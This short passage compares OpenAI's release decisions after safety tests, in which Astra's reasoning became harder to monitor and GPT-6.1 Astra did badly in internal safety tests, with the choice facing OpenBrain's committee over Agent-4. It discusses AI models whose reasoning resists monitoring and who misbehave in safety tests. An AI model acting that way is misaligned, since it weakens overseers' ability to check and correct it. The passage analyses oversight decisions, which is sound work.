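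Two of OpenAI's decisions are closer to the one OpenBrain's committee faces, because both were responses to test results rather than to damage already done. When tests showed that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, OpenAI launched it anyway, with more monitoring and with other tests that suggested it was better aligned. When GPT-6.1 Astra did badly in internal safety tests a few weeks later, OpenAI held it back. The second result was a more direct sign of bad behaviour, and OpenAI already had a usable model on the market. Agent-4's overseers have weaker evidence than that second result, and their fallback, Agent-3, is much less capable than Agent-4.
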